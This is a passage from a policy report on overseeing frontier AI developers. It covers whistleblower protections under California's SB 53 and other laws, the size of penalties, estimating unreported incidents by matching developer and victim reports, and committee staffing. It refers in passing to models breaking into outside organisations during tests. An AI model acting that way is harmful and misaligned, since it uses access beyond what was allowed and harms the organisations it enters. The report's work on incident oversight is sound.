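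SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher on another team may have no protection under it. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that employers must tell staff about their rights and maintain anonymous reporting channels. The statute requires large frontier developers to maintain such a channel.

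The law also limits who may receive the information, as the table shows.

| Who receives the information | Protection under SB 53 | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| A manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Yes | California's general law, for breaches of law |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes | The same |
| A legislative committee | Not listed | California's general law, for testimony about breaches of law; federal law, for reports to Congress of suspected fraud on shareholders |
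| An organisation that a model has broken into | Not listed | Little |
| A journalist | Not listed | Little |

The third row has a gap. Suppose an OpenAI safety engineer tells a state senator about a test that is dangerous but legal. SB 53 covers the danger but does not list the senator as someone the engineer can report to. California's general whistleblower law covers testimony to a public inquiry but requires a suspected breach of the law. A subpoena would strengthen the engineer's position, but adding legislative committees to the list in SB 53 would be better.

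Federal law gives staff of listed companies more protection. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has protected them when they report suspected shareholder fraud to a member or committee of Congress. Anthropic's employees gained this protection when the company went public in November. It would cover reports that the company had misled investors about a serious safety failure, if the employee reasonably believed this, but it would not cover every safety concern.

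The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close much of the gap. It would protect employees and contractors who tell Congress or a regulator about a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if nobody had broken a law. Employers could not remove this protection by contract. Contracts have discouraged criticism before. In 2024, after press reports, OpenAI dropped terms under which departing employees could lose vested shares if they criticised the company. The bill does not appear to have passed.

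Illinois's frontier AI act requires large developers to set up anonymous internal reporting channels from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists these stronger duties among the act's differences from the California and New York laws. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office runs a secure channel for tips. In Britain, workers can make protected disclosures to MPs, but only on matters within the remit of a listed body such as a regulator. Britain has no frontier AI regulator, so a warning about a risky training run might not qualify. The committee's proposed regulator could close this gap too.

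None of these laws would clearly protect someone who gave internal records to a journalist or posted them online. Companies have a fair claim to keep model designs and security weaknesses secret, so a legislature has good reason not to protect every leak. But staff need at least one outside recipient who can understand a technical complaint and act on it. From 2027, California's attorney general must send legislators a yearly anonymized summary of staff reports. A committee could ask how many of those reports led to an investigation.

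### Penalties

Penalties are meant to make a false or missing report cost more than an honest one. California's SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and for large developers the ban also covers statements about whether they have followed their own framework, according to ZwillGen. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million in Illinois, where only the attorney general can bring a case.

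These sums are small for the companies concerned. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for counting as large in either state, takes in about $1.4 million a day. California's maximum is less than one day of that revenue, and Illinois's is a little over two days. The EU's ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover is about 11 days' revenue for a company of any size. A developer might also avoid a delay by hiding a problem. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and no plausible state fine would hurt a developer nearly as much as losing that time.

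The chance of escaping detection weakens the deterrent further. If a company expects one concealed incident in ten to come to light, a $1 million penalty has an expected cost of $100,000. A state can raise that figure by increasing the fine or by improving detection through audits, tips and reports from victims. A listed company may already worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits than about the fine.

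Heavy penalties can also make companies more guarded. The Australian committee recommended that regulators not use information from certain compulsory reports about unauthorised activity to punish the companies that made them. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. This seems reasonable if the protection excludes companies that report late or leave out important facts. Otherwise a developer could file a vague report and claim protection for everything connected with it.

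### Matching developers' reports with victims' reports

A state can find incidents that developers didn't report by asking the organisations that models break into. Many of these organisations already report cyberattacks to a national agency. Andy Burnham said that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* noted that he gave no breakdown. Most of these attacks probably involved people misusing AI, but an agency could check whether any match a developer's tests.

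With two lists of incidents, an agency can also estimate how many are missing from both. Epidemiologists do this for diseases that doctors under-report, and the simplest formula is

N ≈ (A × B) / M

Suppose developers reported 60 break-ins (A) and victims reported 20 (B), with 12 on both lists (M). Developers would then have reported 60% of the break-ins that victims reported. If they reported the same share of all break-ins, the estimated total (N) would be about 100, and about 32 would be on neither list.

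The formula assumes that appearing on one list does not make an incident more likely to appear on the other. That is doubtful, because developers and victims both notice large attacks, and some victims learn of a break-in only when the developer tells them. Both effects increase the overlap between the lists, which makes the estimate too low. The method also leaves out incidents that never touched an outside system. It would still give a committee a rough minimum, which is more than it can learn from the developers' list alone.

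Matching requires dates and the names of the organisations involved. California's yearly summary for legislators will contain only anonymised totals, so the Office of Emergency Services would have to do the matching and publish the result. Legislators could request this now, since the state already accepts reports from the public.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put the defence official Emil Michael in charge of designing a process for reporting them to the government. Congress has not made such reports compulsory. It could ask Michael to include a way for victims to report incidents, and to give the relevant committees the results of any comparison between victims' reports and developers' reports.

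### Staff who can use the reports

Someone has to understand the documents that all these checks produce, and the American government has limited capacity to do so. Its AI testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment had about $20 million a year before it closed in 1995, when a dollar bought about twice as much. The Government Accountability Office now does technology assessments for Congress, but it has many other subjects to cover.

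A legislature needs a few people who can tell when a developer's answer is incomplete, but it does not need to test frontier models itself. One should have worked with AI agents and be able to read their logs. Another should know enough about how developers test models to ask how many times they ran a test and which safeguards they had switched off. The committee also needs an investigator or lawyer who can write precise requests and track what each company has promised. At an assumed $200,000 each, these three people would cost $600,000 a year, and they could probably keep up with the reports from even a broad incident-reporting duty.

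General research staff can prepare members for a hearing. The House of Commons Library published *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing on AI risks and governance, on 12 October, the day before MPs questioned the developers. Such a briefing explains the subject to members of every party, but it cannot replace someone who has read the companies' own records.

Hiring will be difficult because most people with the right experience work for the developers or may want to. The field is small. By the time the Carnegie report on SB 53 came out, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, an adviser had joined OpenAI, and another writer had gone to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives California's incident reports. Legislatures should expect such moves. They should bar committee specialists from owning shares in a developer and make them wait some months before working for one they have investigated.

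A permanent committee would make it easier to keep these people and what they have learned. Australia's temporary joint committee recommended a standing parliamentary committee on AI. American lawmakers have not decided whether to create a new Senate committee. Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has kept its inquiry open and plans to track companies' commitments and return to unanswered questions.

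Staff also need a secure place to work and software that can search millions of words of transcripts. Before any new law takes effect, they can start a single list of known incidents, recording when each began, when the developer noticed it, when the victim learned of it and the source for each date. When the first audit summaries arrive from Illinois, staff can check which of those incidents the auditors examined and ask the developers about the rest.
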